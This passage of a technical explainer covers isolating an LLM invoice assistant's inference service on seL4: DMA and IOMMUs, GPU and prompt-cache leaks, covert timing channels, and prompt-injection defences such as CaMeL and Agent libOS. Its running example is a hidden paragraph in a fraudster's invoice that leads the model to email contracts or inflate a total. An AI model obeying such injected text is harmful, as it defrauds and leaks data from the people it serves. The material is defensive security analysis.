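The proofs in the previous section assume that devices do not access the kernel's memory. An inference service often relies on an accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), which could break this assumption because it reads and writes memory by itself. The service may also hold several clients' data at once, and its speed can reveal what those clients are doing. These problems make the inference service the hardest part of the invoice assistant to isolate.

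### How a device bypasses the page tables

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device transfer data without occupying the processor. To give a prompt to an accelerator, a typical driver does roughly this:

1. It writes a command into memory, such as "copy 40,000 bytes from address A".
2. It writes to one of the device's registers to announce the command.
3. The device reads the command, then fetches the bytes from address A itself.
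4. When the device finishes, it sends an interrupt, which the kernel passes to the driver.

The processor's memory-management unit checks the driver's accesses in steps 1 and 2, but not the device's accesses in step 3. Without further protection, A is a physical address, and the device accepts any value for it. An attacker who controls the driver could make the device copy out the planning service's memory or overwrite a capability table in the kernel. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list describes the same problem with a disk controller, which a driver could direct to "spray disk contents into physical memory".

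According to a reply on the seL4 Foundation's developer list, each device on a modern PCIe connection can start DMA transfers by itself once something has enabled it to. The kernel therefore can't control DMA by guarding one central controller.

### What an IOMMU adds

An IOMMU is hardware that limits which memory a device may read or write. It sits between the devices and main memory and has its own page tables, which the kernel controls. When the accelerator tries to access address A, the IOMMU identifies the device, looks up A in that device's table, and translates the address or blocks the access. If the table covers only the prompt and answer buffers, the fraudster's command to read the planning service's private memory fails.

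Capabilities can also control the IOMMU's translation tables. seL4 Summit slides on Arm's version of the IOMMU describe one type of capability for a device's identifying number and another for the translation settings it uses. A program without the right capabilities can't give a device access to more memory. When the system revokes a device's access, it has to clear the IOMMU's copies of recent translations and wait for transfers in progress to finish before it reassigns the memory.

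The IOMMU protects the rest of the machine from the accelerator, but it does little to protect the accelerator's users from each other. Many accelerators have their own memory, and accesses within it never pass through the IOMMU. Several components therefore remain in the trusted computing base:

| Component | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| The IOMMU and the code that fills its tables | Protection of the kernel and other domains from the device |
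| The accelerator's driver | The secrecy of every prompt and answer that passes through it |
| The firmware, which is software inside the device | The same, and correct results |
| The accelerator's own memory management | Separation of clients whose data is in the accelerator's memory |

The driver usually sets up the accelerator's own page tables, so an attacker who controls the driver can read every client's data on the accelerator. Putting the driver in a separate domain from the rest of the inference server would stop a bug in the code that reads prompts from giving an attacker direct control of the device, although the driver would still handle every client's data.

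Some devices can appear as several virtual devices, each with its own IOMMU table. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025), a presentation about seL4 on servers, shows a network card that does this. Two drivers can then share the card without access to each other's buffers in main memory, but they still depend on the card to keep their traffic separate. Neutrality notes that seL4 is "not the (only) root of trust" and lists firmware among the other things a user has to trust.

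### The state of IOMMU support on seL4

seL4 has had code for Intel's and Arm's IOMMUs for years, but the seL4 Foundation describes this support as unverified. For the kernel's proofs to apply to a system with DMA, the seL4 Foundation says that someone must formally verify the drivers of the devices involved. That is realistic for a small network driver, but hardly for a modern GPU driver.

Heiser's *TS R&D Update* (September 2025) listed IOMMU support on x86 processors as work still to be done for his group's operating-system services. A year later, his abstract for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit listed "work on a clean model for IOMMU support" among current activities. Some seL4 systems let developers use an IOMMU in 2026, and developers should use it there, but they can't cite a proof that the kernel manages it correctly.

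Drivers are also scarce. Trustworthy Systems' *Research on Device Drivers* lists GPU support only for two-dimensional graphics, through a Linux driver in a virtual machine. To run a language model on a GPU, a developer would probably have to give the GPU to a Linux virtual machine that contains the manufacturer's driver. The inference domain would then include the entire Linux system, and the domain's isolation would depend on the unverified IOMMU code.

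Running a small model on the processor's own cores avoids the accelerator, so the ordinary page tables apply to the whole inference service, but it is slower. Generating a token with a conventional model requires reading nearly all its weights. With 16 gigabytes (GB) of weights and an assumed memory speed of 100 GB per second, the limit is about 6 tokens per second. An accelerator that reads 1,000 GB per second could reach about 60. Six tokens per second might be enough for totalling invoices overnight, but would be tedious for a conversation. The disk and network card would still use DMA, so the machine would need an IOMMU or trusted drivers for them.

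### Several clients in one inference service

An inference server holds three kinds of data: the weights, which are the same for all clients; the prompts and answers, which belong to individual clients; and the attention state, often called the key-value cache. The attention state consists of numbers that the model computes for each token and reuses for every later one.

The attention state can be large. For example, a model with 32 layers might store 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. Each token then needs 32 × 2,048 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, so a 10,000-token conversation takes about 1.3 GB. The state is sensitive because it depends on every token in the conversation.

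If the bookkeeper and a colleague share the server, only the server's code keeps their data apart, because the kernel treats the server as a single domain. A mistake in one index could attach the colleague's attention state to the bookkeeper's conversation. The same risk exists between two tasks of one user, for example if the invoice task, with its hostile text, shares a server with a task that reads the contracts.

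### LeftoverLocals

An accelerator can also leak a server's data after the server's program has finished running on it. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. GPU programs keep intermediate results in small areas of fast "local memory", which the affected models didn't clear between programs. An attacker with an ordinary account on the same machine could run a GPU program that read whatever the previous one had left there.

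The researchers used this to reconstruct a language model's answers from another user's process. On one AMD card, they recovered about 181 megabytes per query to a 7-billion-parameter model.

Apple fixed LeftoverLocals in its newest chips of the time, but some older devices remained exposed. Qualcomm and Imagination issued fixes, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears local memory and prevents different processes from running on the GPU at the same time. The flaw is therefore mostly resolved on updated hardware, but it shows that the kernel's guarantees may not extend to a device. seL4 clears ordinary memory before reusing it but has no access to a GPU's local memory. An IOMMU wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker read the data inside the GPU.

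### Leaks through shared prompt caches

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of standing instructions. A server can start answering sooner if it caches the attention state for that text and reuses it when another prompt begins the same way. If clients share this cache, one client can learn from the delay before an answer whether another has recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning.

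In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu and colleagues tested whether commercial model providers shared prompt caches between users. They sent a prompt from one account, sent prompts with the same beginning from another, and compared the response times with those for fresh random text. They detected sharing at seven providers, including OpenAI. After they reported the results, at least five providers made changes. The timing difference was measurable over the internet, but the researchers didn't extract real customers' prompts.

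How much an attacker could learn depends partly on the cache's design. Suppose the cache can match any number of tokens, and the attacker has 1,000 plausible candidates for each of the next ten. Testing one position at a time takes at most 10,000 guesses, compared with 10³⁰ for testing all ten at once. Each wrong guess enters the cache, so the attacker has to avoid mistaking an earlier guess for the victim's prompt. If the server stores attention state only in blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker has to get a whole block right before the delay changes. This makes free text much harder to recover, but it doesn't help much when the attacker knows the standard wording and needs only a supplier's name.

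### What the remedies cost

Suppose eight clients use the 16 GB model, each with a 10,000-token conversation, on an accelerator that reads 1,000 GB per second. The remedies compare roughly as follows:

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate inference service for each client | Server bugs that mix clients' data | Up to 128 GB for weights instead of 16 |
| An accelerator divided by its hardware | Most direct sharing of memory between clients | A copy of the weights in each part, with a fraction of the speed |
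| One client at a time, with clearing in between | Reading of leftover data | A loss of about four-fifths of the total output |
| A separate prompt cache for each client | Timing leaks from reused prompts | Repeated work and storage for common instructions |

The third drawback is that the accelerator can no longer process clients together. For each new token, it has to read 16 GB of weights, but one read can serve all eight clients in the same pass. It also reads 1.3 GB of attention state for each client. The eight clients therefore need about 26 milliseconds per token together, but 8 × 17.3, or about 138 milliseconds, one after another. Clearing a client's 1.3 GB takes only another millisecond or two.

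Dividing the hardware works well only if the model fits in the memory of one part. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature can split some data-centre GPUs into as many as seven parts, each with its own memory. An 80 GB GPU split into seven has about 10 GB in each part, too little for the 16 GB model.

Separate prompt caches are the best default, since the server can label each entry with the client's badge and reuse it only for that badge. If all eight clients have the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, separate caches use about 2.1 GB instead of 0.26 GB, and the server processes the instructions once per client. The server's code still has to enforce the labels, so a separate server and accelerator may be worth the expense for contracts or medical records, where a bug in that code could do serious harm.

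Even separate services can affect each other's speed if they share an accelerator. A client that sends long prompts slows down its neighbours, and they can measure the slowdown. Two programs can exchange data this way, with one causing slowdowns and the other measuring them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could let an untrusted program process private data without the program passing that data to anyone else. Blocking files and messages isn't enough. The program might hide information in the amount of a bill it sends its owner, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read the variations as a code. Lampson called the second method a covert channel, meaning a channel not intended for communication.

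Suppose the fraudster controls the file worker, which can read the invoices but has no network access, and a weather plug-in, which can use the network but cannot read documents. The two share a processor core in turns of 10 milliseconds. The file worker sends a 1 by filling the core's cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, with its own data, and a 0 by leaving the cache alone. The plug-in then times how long it takes to read its own memory. Slow reads indicate a 1, because the file worker has pushed the plug-in's data out of the cache.

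One bit takes two turns, or 20 milliseconds, so the channel carries 50 bits per second. An invoice reference or account number of 12 characters, at 8 bits each, takes about two seconds. A 40,000-byte document (320,000 bits) takes 6,400 seconds, or nearly two hours. If the plug-in can tell 64 groups of cache entries apart and the sender sends one bit through each, the same document takes 100 seconds.

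Noise slows the channel without closing it. If each bit has a probability *p* of arriving wrong, the most that reliable coding can achieve is this fraction of the original rate:

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 this is 0.53, which leaves about 27 bits per second. The account number now takes about four seconds.

Every page table and capability in this example works correctly, and seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. Destroying the file worker as soon as the task ends would limit the loss of large documents but do little to protect passwords and account numbers.

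### Time protection

Trustworthy Systems' approach, which it calls time protection by analogy with memory protection, aims to make a program's speed independent of what programs in other security domains have done. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the operating system must either divide each shared part of the processor between domains or restore it to a known state before another domain runs.

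The larger caches outside the individual cores can be divided between domains. The physical address of data determines which region of the cache it can occupy. With cache colouring, the operating system gives each domain only memory that maps to its own regions, or colours, so the file worker can't push out the plug-in's data. The division is wasteful because colours have a fixed size. According to Sison's slides *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), a typical Arm board has only 16 colours.

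The small caches inside a core, and its records of recent branches and address translations, can't be divided this way. The kernel has to flush them, which means overwriting them with fixed contents, when it switches domains. Heiser (2022), in *seL4 Research Update*, outlines the switch:

1. The kernel notes the starting time, *T*₀.
2. It switches to the next domain's context.
3. It flushes the state inside the core.
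4. It waits until *T*₀ plus the longest time that the switch could take.
5. It sets the timer for the next turn and lets the new domain run.

Without the fourth step, the plug-in could learn something about the previous program from the length of the switch, since flushing takes longer when that program has left more modified data in the cache.

The kernel's own code and data could also carry signals through the cache. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* describes giving each partition its own copy of the kernel, with only a small amount of shared data that the kernel accesses in a predictable way. The group also assigns interrupts to partitions, so that one partition's devices don't interrupt another's work.

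These mechanisms were effective in tests on x86 and Arm processors, but only where the hardware allowed it. Sison reports that the tested processors had no instructions for flushing many of the elements inside a core and sometimes no way to switch them off, so some channels could not be closed. On x86, the kernel also couldn't flush the innermost cache without flushing all the larger ones.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have added the missing features to Cheshire, an open RISC-V design, but ordinary PCs sold in 2026 still lack them. A single instruction, fence.t, flushes the state inside a core and waits until a set time. Cheshire's outer cache can be split into parts of different sizes, and the kernel can flush each part separately. Trustworthy Systems calls fence.t low-overhead, based on an evaluation by the instruction's designers. A RISC-V working group is considering fence.t for the standard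 instruction set.

### The cost of one-way communication

The overhead of time protection depends on how often domains switch and how much they share. If each switch took 100 microseconds and domains switched every 10 milliseconds, for example, switching would use 1% of the processor's time. Switching at every call between services would take far more time, so it makes sense to put services that call each other often in the same security domain. The invoice and contracts tasks could each have their own domain.

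A task with read-only access to shared memory can still pass data back to the task that shares it. Suppose the contracts task may read a page of exchange rates from the invoice task but must send nothing back. When the contracts task reads the page, it changes what is in the cache, and the invoice task can detect this by timing its own accesses to the page.

Sison describes how Varun Sethu, a student in the group, tested ways to prevent this on seL4. Copying the data between separate pages closed the channel but added roughly 19–34% overhead per page. Reserving cache colours for shared memory wasted space. Sethu also tried resetting the cache by reading a fixed set of data into it, but the channel still leaked when the shared buffer was too large. As of September 2026, the group was using Cheshire's ability to flush part of the outer cache and was adding the necessary waiting time.

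### The proof of time protection in 2026

seL4's developers want to prove that time protection works, without having to reason about the duration of every instruction. Heiser reduces the problem to properties that existing methods can handle. The proof has to show that the kernel flushes everything it can't divide, that its accesses to shared data always find the cache in the same state, and that the waiting loop ends only when a simple counter reaches the right value.

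The counter's target must still be long enough. Heiser (2026) explains in *MCS Safety* that Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions can take, which is one reason his group moved its timing analysis to RISC-V. The company PlanV is working out the delays from the RISC-V processor's design.

The proof is unfinished. The project paused when its Australian funding ran out and restarted in 2025 with German support. The first approach kept a changing list of the memory addresses the kernel had touched. According to Sison, the list changed in more than 125 places, and over 685 breakages in existing proofs remained after the team repaired others. With the new approach, the team fixes the permitted addresses in advance and aims to show that the kernel's references never lead outside them. In September 2026 the team was still proving this for the abstract model of the kernel and extending the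 argument to the C code.

The current proof effort covers domains that exchange nothing, and one-way communication will be verified later. None of this work covers the caches inside an accelerator, so two domains that share a GPU might still signal to each other through it. A designer could have the inference service release answers only at fixed intervals, but everyone would then wait as long as the slowest permitted answer takes.

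### KataOS, CantripOS and Cohesix

Google announced KataOS in 2022 as an open-source operating system for small devices that run machine learning, and later renamed it CantripOS. It uses seL4, and most of its other code is in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Google designed it together with a RISC-V hardware platform called Sparrow. Applications use a system service, the ML coordinator, to load and run models instead of controlling the accelerator themselves.

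This is a sensible way to connect an accelerator to seL4, because one small service holds the dangerous access and the same developers can design both the hardware and the software. But Google designed it for small models that do tasks such as recognising sounds or images from a sensor. A language model needs thousands of times more memory and, in practice, a commercial accelerator with a large driver not written for seL4.

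By contrast, Cohesix, an open-source project for managing groups of GPU machines, keeps the accelerator out of the seL4 system. Its seL4 part keeps logs, issues time-limited leases for GPUs, and controls who may start a job. Nvidia's software stays on an ordinary host computer, where a bridge program receives the instructions and enforces the leases.

Cohesix can therefore protect the decision about who should use a GPU, but not the prompts on it. An attacker who controls the host can read the prompts and ignore the leases. The first beta runs in the QEMU emulator, although the intended target is physical Arm boards. If QEMU runs on the same host as the GPU, the attacker can also read the seL4 system's memory. The project describes Cohesix as "infrastructure for AGI", but the beta leaves the hardest part of inference to the host.

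### AgenTEE and confidential virtual machines

A confidential virtual machine uses processor features to keep its memory secret even from the hypervisor that runs it. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent on an Arm device among three kinds of these machines. One holds the agent's own program, another holds the inference engine, and others hold third-party applications. Outsiders can verify what software each machine started with, and the machines communicate only through explicit channels.

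AgenTEE's division resembles the invoice assistant's, but it addresses a different threat. seL4 protects services from each other, and users have to trust the kernel. AgenTEE also protects the model's weights and the developer's instructions from the device's operating system, and potentially from the device's owner. This requires users to trust the processor's confidential-computing features and the firmware that manages them.

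Abdollahi and colleagues measured running times less than 5.15% longer than with separate processes on an ordinary operating system. That would add at most about half a second to a ten-second task, which seems acceptable for protecting valuable weights. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.01% calculated earlier for seL4, which counted only the crossings between domains.

Confidential virtual machines don't secure an accelerator by themselves. If the inference engine uses a GPU, the GPU must also attest its firmware and protect data moving to and from its memory. The virtual machines may still share processor caches, so timing channels remain unless something else closes them.

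The two approaches can work together. In an abstract for the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Alexander Weidinger of the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes running seL4 inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware. The processor keeps the cloud provider's software out of the virtual machine, and seL4 can separate the services inside it with much less code than Linux. His team had replaced the usual startup software with a much smaller program and was still adding a way for outsiders to check what the machine is running.

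## Harm done with authority that was properly granted

A kernel can control whether the mail worker may send a message to the mail gateway, but it can't determine whether the message helps the bookkeeper. Better proofs, an IOMMU and time protection don't give it that ability. Operating-system designers knew about this problem long before language models existed, and capabilities solved an early version of it.

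### Hardy's compiler

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so it had permission to write to any file in SYSX.
2. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.
3. The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A user gave its name as the place for the debugging output.
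4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority both from the user who ran it and from its own permission for SYSX, and it couldn't specify which to use. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy.

The obvious fixes don't work well. If the compiler blocked all user output to SYSX, people with a legitimate reason to put files there couldn't do so. If it blocked output only to the billing file, someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

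In a capability system, the compiler has a capability to the statistics file, and the user has to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability to the billing file can't direct the debugging output there. The compiler uses one capability for each job and doesn't need file names.

### A language model as the deputy

Hardy's solution works because the compiler's programmer decided in advance which capability to use for which job, and nothing a user types can change that decision. In an agent, a language model may make the choice while the program runs, after reading text from strangers.

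Suppose a developer gives the planning service capabilities to read invoices, read contracts and send mail to anyone. The fraudster has none of these capabilities and can't forge them. But if the grey paragraph leads the model to email a contract, the planning service will use its own capabilities to read and send it.

| | Original compiler | Compiler with capabilities | Agent with several capabilities |
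|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider supplies | A file name | A capability | Text |
| What selects the authority | The operating system's rules | The compiler's fixed code | The model, after reading the text |
| Can the outsider misuse the deputy's authority? | Yes | No | Yes, if the model complies |

The seven-domain design restores much of Hardy's solution because the bookkeeper fixes the folder and the address before the model reads an invoice, but the model still writes the text of the email.

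### A permitted email with a false total

Suppose the 12 invoices add up to £18,460, including £640 from the fraudster. The grey paragraph instructs the model to count the £640 as £6,400. The model reports a total of £24,220 and proposes an email to the accountant, which then goes through these checks:

| Who or what checks | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Does the mail worker have the right to send to the gateway? | Yes |
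| Orchestrator | May the planning service use this tool, and is the address right? | Yes |
| Mail gateway | Is the accountant the only recipient, and is one email left? | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | Does the email look right? | Probably |

Every check works correctly, and the accountant gets a false total.

Ordinary code could do the addition, which would prevent arithmetic mistakes. But if the invoices have varied layouts, a model may still have to find the amount on each one, and it could return £6,400 for the fraudster's invoice. The approval display could show the 12 amounts beside pictures of the invoices. The bookkeeper would then make 12 simple comparisons instead of judging whether £24,220 seems plausible.

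The fraudster could also print a £6,400 charge in ordinary black type for goods that nobody ordered. The total would then match the invoices, so the office would need to compare the invoices with its purchase orders to detect the fraud.

### Harmful combinations

A sequence of calls can do harm even if each call is acceptable by itself. Zhao and colleagues call this a capability-composition attack. In their example, an agent is allowed to read from an internal service, summarise the data with a model and write a report. An attacker can use these three steps to leak secrets.

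The bookkeeper might let one assistant read contracts to list their renewal dates and also answer suppliers' emails. A hostile email could cause the assistant to read a contract and put the text in its reply. A check that considers each call separately would allow both steps.

Listing the forbidden sequences isn't practical. With 30 tools, there are 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs of different tools and 24,360 ordered triples. The order of the tools is also a poor indicator of harm, since reading a document and then sending an email is a large part of normal office work. The rule has to depend on which data the agent read and where that data is going.

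Tsao, chief information security officer at the software company Notion, writes in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* that it is particularly dangerous for the same model to read untrusted instructions, see sensitive data and communicate with the outside world. Tsao compares this to giving a press secretary everyone's private emails and relying on a policy memo to keep them secret.

### Whether kernel objects are the wrong level

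Zou and colleagues argue that an operating-system kernel works at the wrong level to deal with these attacks. It controls access to files, processes and sockets, while an agent's failures involve intents, memories and plans. For example, an agent might write a file whose contents come from a false memory that an attacker planted. The system call looks the same as one for a harmless file, which is why AgentKernel adds checks above the ordinary kernel.

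But a kernel can prevent some harmful combinations without detecting that they are harmful. Contract text has no intended route out if no domain that can receive it, directly or through other domains, can also send data outside. The kernel can enforce this separation through endpoints and memory mappings alone. The separation holds for every sequence of tool calls, including those the designer never considered, although covert channels may remain.

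Tsao's Causal Isolation Architecture takes a similar approach. It puts the three dangerous abilities in isolated components and passes only data of specified types between them. In a limited test with OpenAI and Anthropic models, Tsao observed no leaks through the protected path and measured usefulness of 83% to 100%. Comparable single-agent systems leaked private facts. These results are encouraging but come from the designer's own test.

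The separation is harder to maintain when a task needs both private data and outside contact, such as sending a client the contract she requested. Some component then has to decide which private data may be sent out. Tsao uses a "release judge", which considers how far to trust the requester and how sensitive the source is. That decision depends on what the data means, so Zou and colleagues are right that a kernel can't make it.

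Narrow message formats limit how much each message can leak. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit. An amount between £0.00 and £999,999.99 has 100 million possible values, or about 27 bits. A 12-character password takes 96 bits at 8 bits per character, so an attacker could hide it in four such amounts, or in one short sentence of free text.

Choosing just one level would be a mistake, because separate domains give strong protection where a task allows them, but the other cases need rules that follow the data.

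### Labels that follow the data

An information-flow label records how secret a piece of data is and how far to trust its origin. When a program combines several pieces, the result gets the highest secrecy and the lowest trust among them. Before data leaves, the system compares its label with what the destination may receive. AgenticOS's manifest, for instance, can allow a flow, forbid it or require human approval.

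Labels work less well with a language model, because any word of its answer may depend on any part of its prompt. Zou and colleagues give the example of a session with three sources:

| Source | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's stated preference | Trusted | Public |
| A private email | Trusted | Secret |
| Text from a web page | Untrusted | Public |
| The whole session | Untrusted | Secret |

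If everything the agent remembers gets the label in the last row, even a harmless preference becomes untrusted and secret. This is safe, but it makes most of the agent's memory unusable.

AgentKernel instead labels each remembered item. It divides the conversation by source, identifies which parts support an item, and looks for the least restrictive label that fits. The preference can then stay trusted and public. However, an attacker may write text that obscures where an item came from, which could give the item too lenient a label. Zou and colleagues accept this risk and rely on AgentKernel's limits on tools as a second defence.

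AgentKernel also uses language models to screen some inputs and judge some actions, so an attacker may be able to fool part of its trusted computing base. Zou and colleagues say that thorough tests of its speed and security are still pending.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Training can teach a model to resist prompt injection, but *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (2025) points out that only the model's provider can apply it. Other defences work with any model by limiting what hostile text can influence.

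CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") is a design from Google DeepMind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how it improves on his earlier proposal, the Dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the task and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

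DeepMind's researchers found a weakness in this pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can add text to the notes may get it to return a different one. The assistant would then follow its original plan but send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore controls both the steps and the data they use:

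1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When it needs information from untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model for an answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and who may read it. Values derived from others keep track of that origin.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If an address came from an untrusted document and isn't already known, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

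The CaMeL paper uses "capabilities" for tags attached to values, but these aren't capabilities in seL4's sense, because having a tagged value doesn't give a program the right to do anything.

For the invoice task, the privileged model might write a program like this:

```
total = 0
for invoice in read_invoices():
    amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", invoice, number)
    total = total + amount
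send_email(accountant, total)
```

The model writes these steps before anyone opens an invoice, so the grey paragraph can't add one that reads the contracts. It also can't put a sentence about a new bank account in the email, because each of the quarantined model's answers must be a number. But that model can still return 6,400 instead of 640, and the accountant would get the same false total as before.

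A microkernel could strengthen this division by running the quarantined model in a domain with no capability to any tool. An attacker who took over the model's software would still have to go through the interpreter to reach a tool. The interpreter and its policies would still have to be trusted.

### CaMeL's results and limits

DeepMind's researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that use tools. In a passage Willison quotes, they say CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks. Both claims can be true if "solves" means stopping attacks, but a third of the tasks would still be incomplete. The 67% figure is somewhat uncertain because accounts of the completion rate differ and Tallam and Miller's citation for it leads to an unrelated paper.

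The researchers acknowledge that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Users have to write and maintain the security policies, and frequent requests for approval may tire them.

Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, add several other limits:

- CaMeL trusts the user's original request. If the bookkeeper pastes in a request that a fraudster wrote, the fraudster controls the plan.
- It doesn't check the final text for instructions aimed at people. A summary could repeat a line from a document telling the reader to forward a file.
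- A program can reveal a secret through its behaviour. If it contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the website's log shows the number. Errors and timing can also leak information.
- Using two models costs time and money. At one to two seconds per request, reading ten emails one after another could take more than ten seconds.

CaMeL also works best on tasks whose steps follow from the user's request. It can write a program for "total these invoices" but not for "do what this supplier asks", because the supplier's instructions are in the untrusted email.

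Willison describes a simpler pattern that is enough for some tasks, in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. A hostile file can cause its sub-agent to report it as relevant, but it can't change the answer for another file. The program still has to treat the selected files as untrusted when it uses their contents.

### Agent libOS: two conditions

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that doesn't require a trusted plan. The model may propose anything, and the runtime checks each operation just before it affects a resource. The runtime applies one condition to the operation and another to any data that leaves.

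The condition for an operation, where ∧ means "and", is:

```
OpAdmit(p, r) ≡ live(p) ∧ cap(Cₚ, r) ∧ ceiling(Mₚ, r)
                ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)
```

Here *p* is the agent's process and *r* is its request. The process must be active, and its capabilities, *C*ₚ, must include one for the request. The request must fall within the task's limits, *M*ₚ, and a policy or a person must approve it, though human approval can't make up for a missing capability. The request must also fit the budget and go through the specific operation that controls the resource.

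The condition for sending data, where ∨ means "or", is:

```
FlowAdmit(p, r, x, s) ≡ sources(x) = V ∧ labels(V) = ℓ
                        ∧ (clear(s, ℓ) ∨ consume(release(p, x, s, V, ℓ)))
                        ∧ integrity(ℓ) ≥ minIntegrity(r)
```

Here *x* is the data, *s* is its destination, *V* is the set of source versions it came from, and ℓ is their combined label. The runtime determines the sources and labels, so the model can't label a document public. The destination must be cleared for data with that label, or a person must have approved a one-time release. The data must also be trustworthy enough for the operation.

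Suppose the assistant may read contracts and email the accountant, but the accountant's address isn't cleared for contracts. An email containing contract text would pass the check on the assistant's permissions but fail the check on the recipient's clearance, so the runtime would block this harmful combination of individually permitted steps.

The false total is harder to stop because a correct total would come from the same untrusted invoices. If sending mail requires trusted data, the runtime will block both, and a one-time release can't waive this requirement. If the designer accepts untrusted data, both can go out. A person with special authority could mark the total as trusted, but would first have to check that it was correct. Zhang acknowledges that prompt injection can still cause a harmful action that the task's policy permits.

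Agent libOS applies the same two conditions to the version-control program Git. Permission to run Git with any arguments is very broad, because Git's settings can launch other programs or change where data goes. Agent libOS gives the model a fixed set of Git operations instead. An agent with permission to use a repository still can't send secret data to a remote copy that isn't cleared to receive it.

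### What the Agent libOS tests measured

Zhang first ran 33 scripted tasks on Agent libOS and on three deliberately simple alternatives. No model made decisions in these tests. The results were:

| System | Unauthorised effects, out of all effects performed | Permitted actions wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Confirmation before tool calls | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
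| Fixed limits by type of tool | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
| Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |

The 0 of 119 means that 119 effects took place and all were authorised, not that Agent libOS stopped 119 attacks. The alternatives show what happens without particular checks, but Zhang doesn't present them as a fair test of other products.

Removing parts of Agent libOS gives some evidence that two of them matter. When processes' names for stored objects were not kept separate, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised. When child processes could keep authority they should have lost, 1 of 120 was. Removing the approval check produced no unauthorised effects, so these tasks are a weak test of how much approval helps.

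Zhang also ran Agent libOS 42 times with a real model. Twelve runs covered software maintenance, a customer website, research and data analysis, and all 12 were safe and completed their tasks. In the website task, the agent had to ignore an injected instruction and issue one partial refund. The other 30 runs compared two ways of presenting tools to the model, and for each way, 13 of 15 runs were fully correct.

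Zhang calls the results "descriptive" because they cover a small, fixed set of tasks and one model configuration. They don't estimate how often the system would fail elsewhere. Even if the 12 safe runs were a random sample, a system that failed 22% of the time would still produce 12 safe runs in a row about 5% of the time.

Agent libOS runs in an ordinary Python process, and Zhang does not claim that it provides kernel-grade isolation. Its trusted computing base includes Python, the host operating system and the programs that provide its tools. An attacker who can run code with the host account's authority can bypass both conditions. Zhang recommends stronger isolation, such as containers or small virtual machines, for components that could run such code. A microkernel could also isolate those components by letting them reach files and the network only through the runtime.

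### Human approval as the last check

A person can notice things that no label records, for example that a supplier has never charged more than £1,000. But people don't check carefully when they have to approve too much. In 2023, Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible and that approval was likely to "catastrophically fail" as a security measure. He didn't measure this, but the CaMeL paper raises the same concern.

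Suppose the assistant asks the bookkeeper for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 2,000 is harmful. She would see a harmful request about once every 50 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. By then she would probably have stopped reading each one closely.

Tallam and Miller suggest matching the approval to the risk. Reading public or openly available internal data would need only a basic check of its origin. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data. Sending email, transferring money and other actions that are visible outside or hard to undo would need stronger approval. If this reduced the bookkeeper's 40 requests to four, she could spend ten times as long on each.

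The request also has to show something she can judge. She can recognise the accountant's address and notice an unexpected attachment, but she has little basis for judging the figure £24,220. The display could highlight that one supplier accounts for £6,400 and show that invoice next to the amount. If an email contains new bank details, she should call the supplier on a phone number she already has, since the fraudster may control every phone number on the invoice.

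An approval should cover only what the approver saw. Agent libOS ties a one-time release to the exact content, its sources, the destination and a deadline. If the draft changes, the old release no longer works. The mail gateway's approval step provides a similar guarantee for the invoice assistant.

The harm a careless click can do also depends on what the click can authorise. If a prompt could grant new access, a tired bookkeeper might give the fraudster the contracts. In the invoice assistant, approving an email can't add a recipient or open another folder, so the worst she can approve is a bad email to her own accountant.
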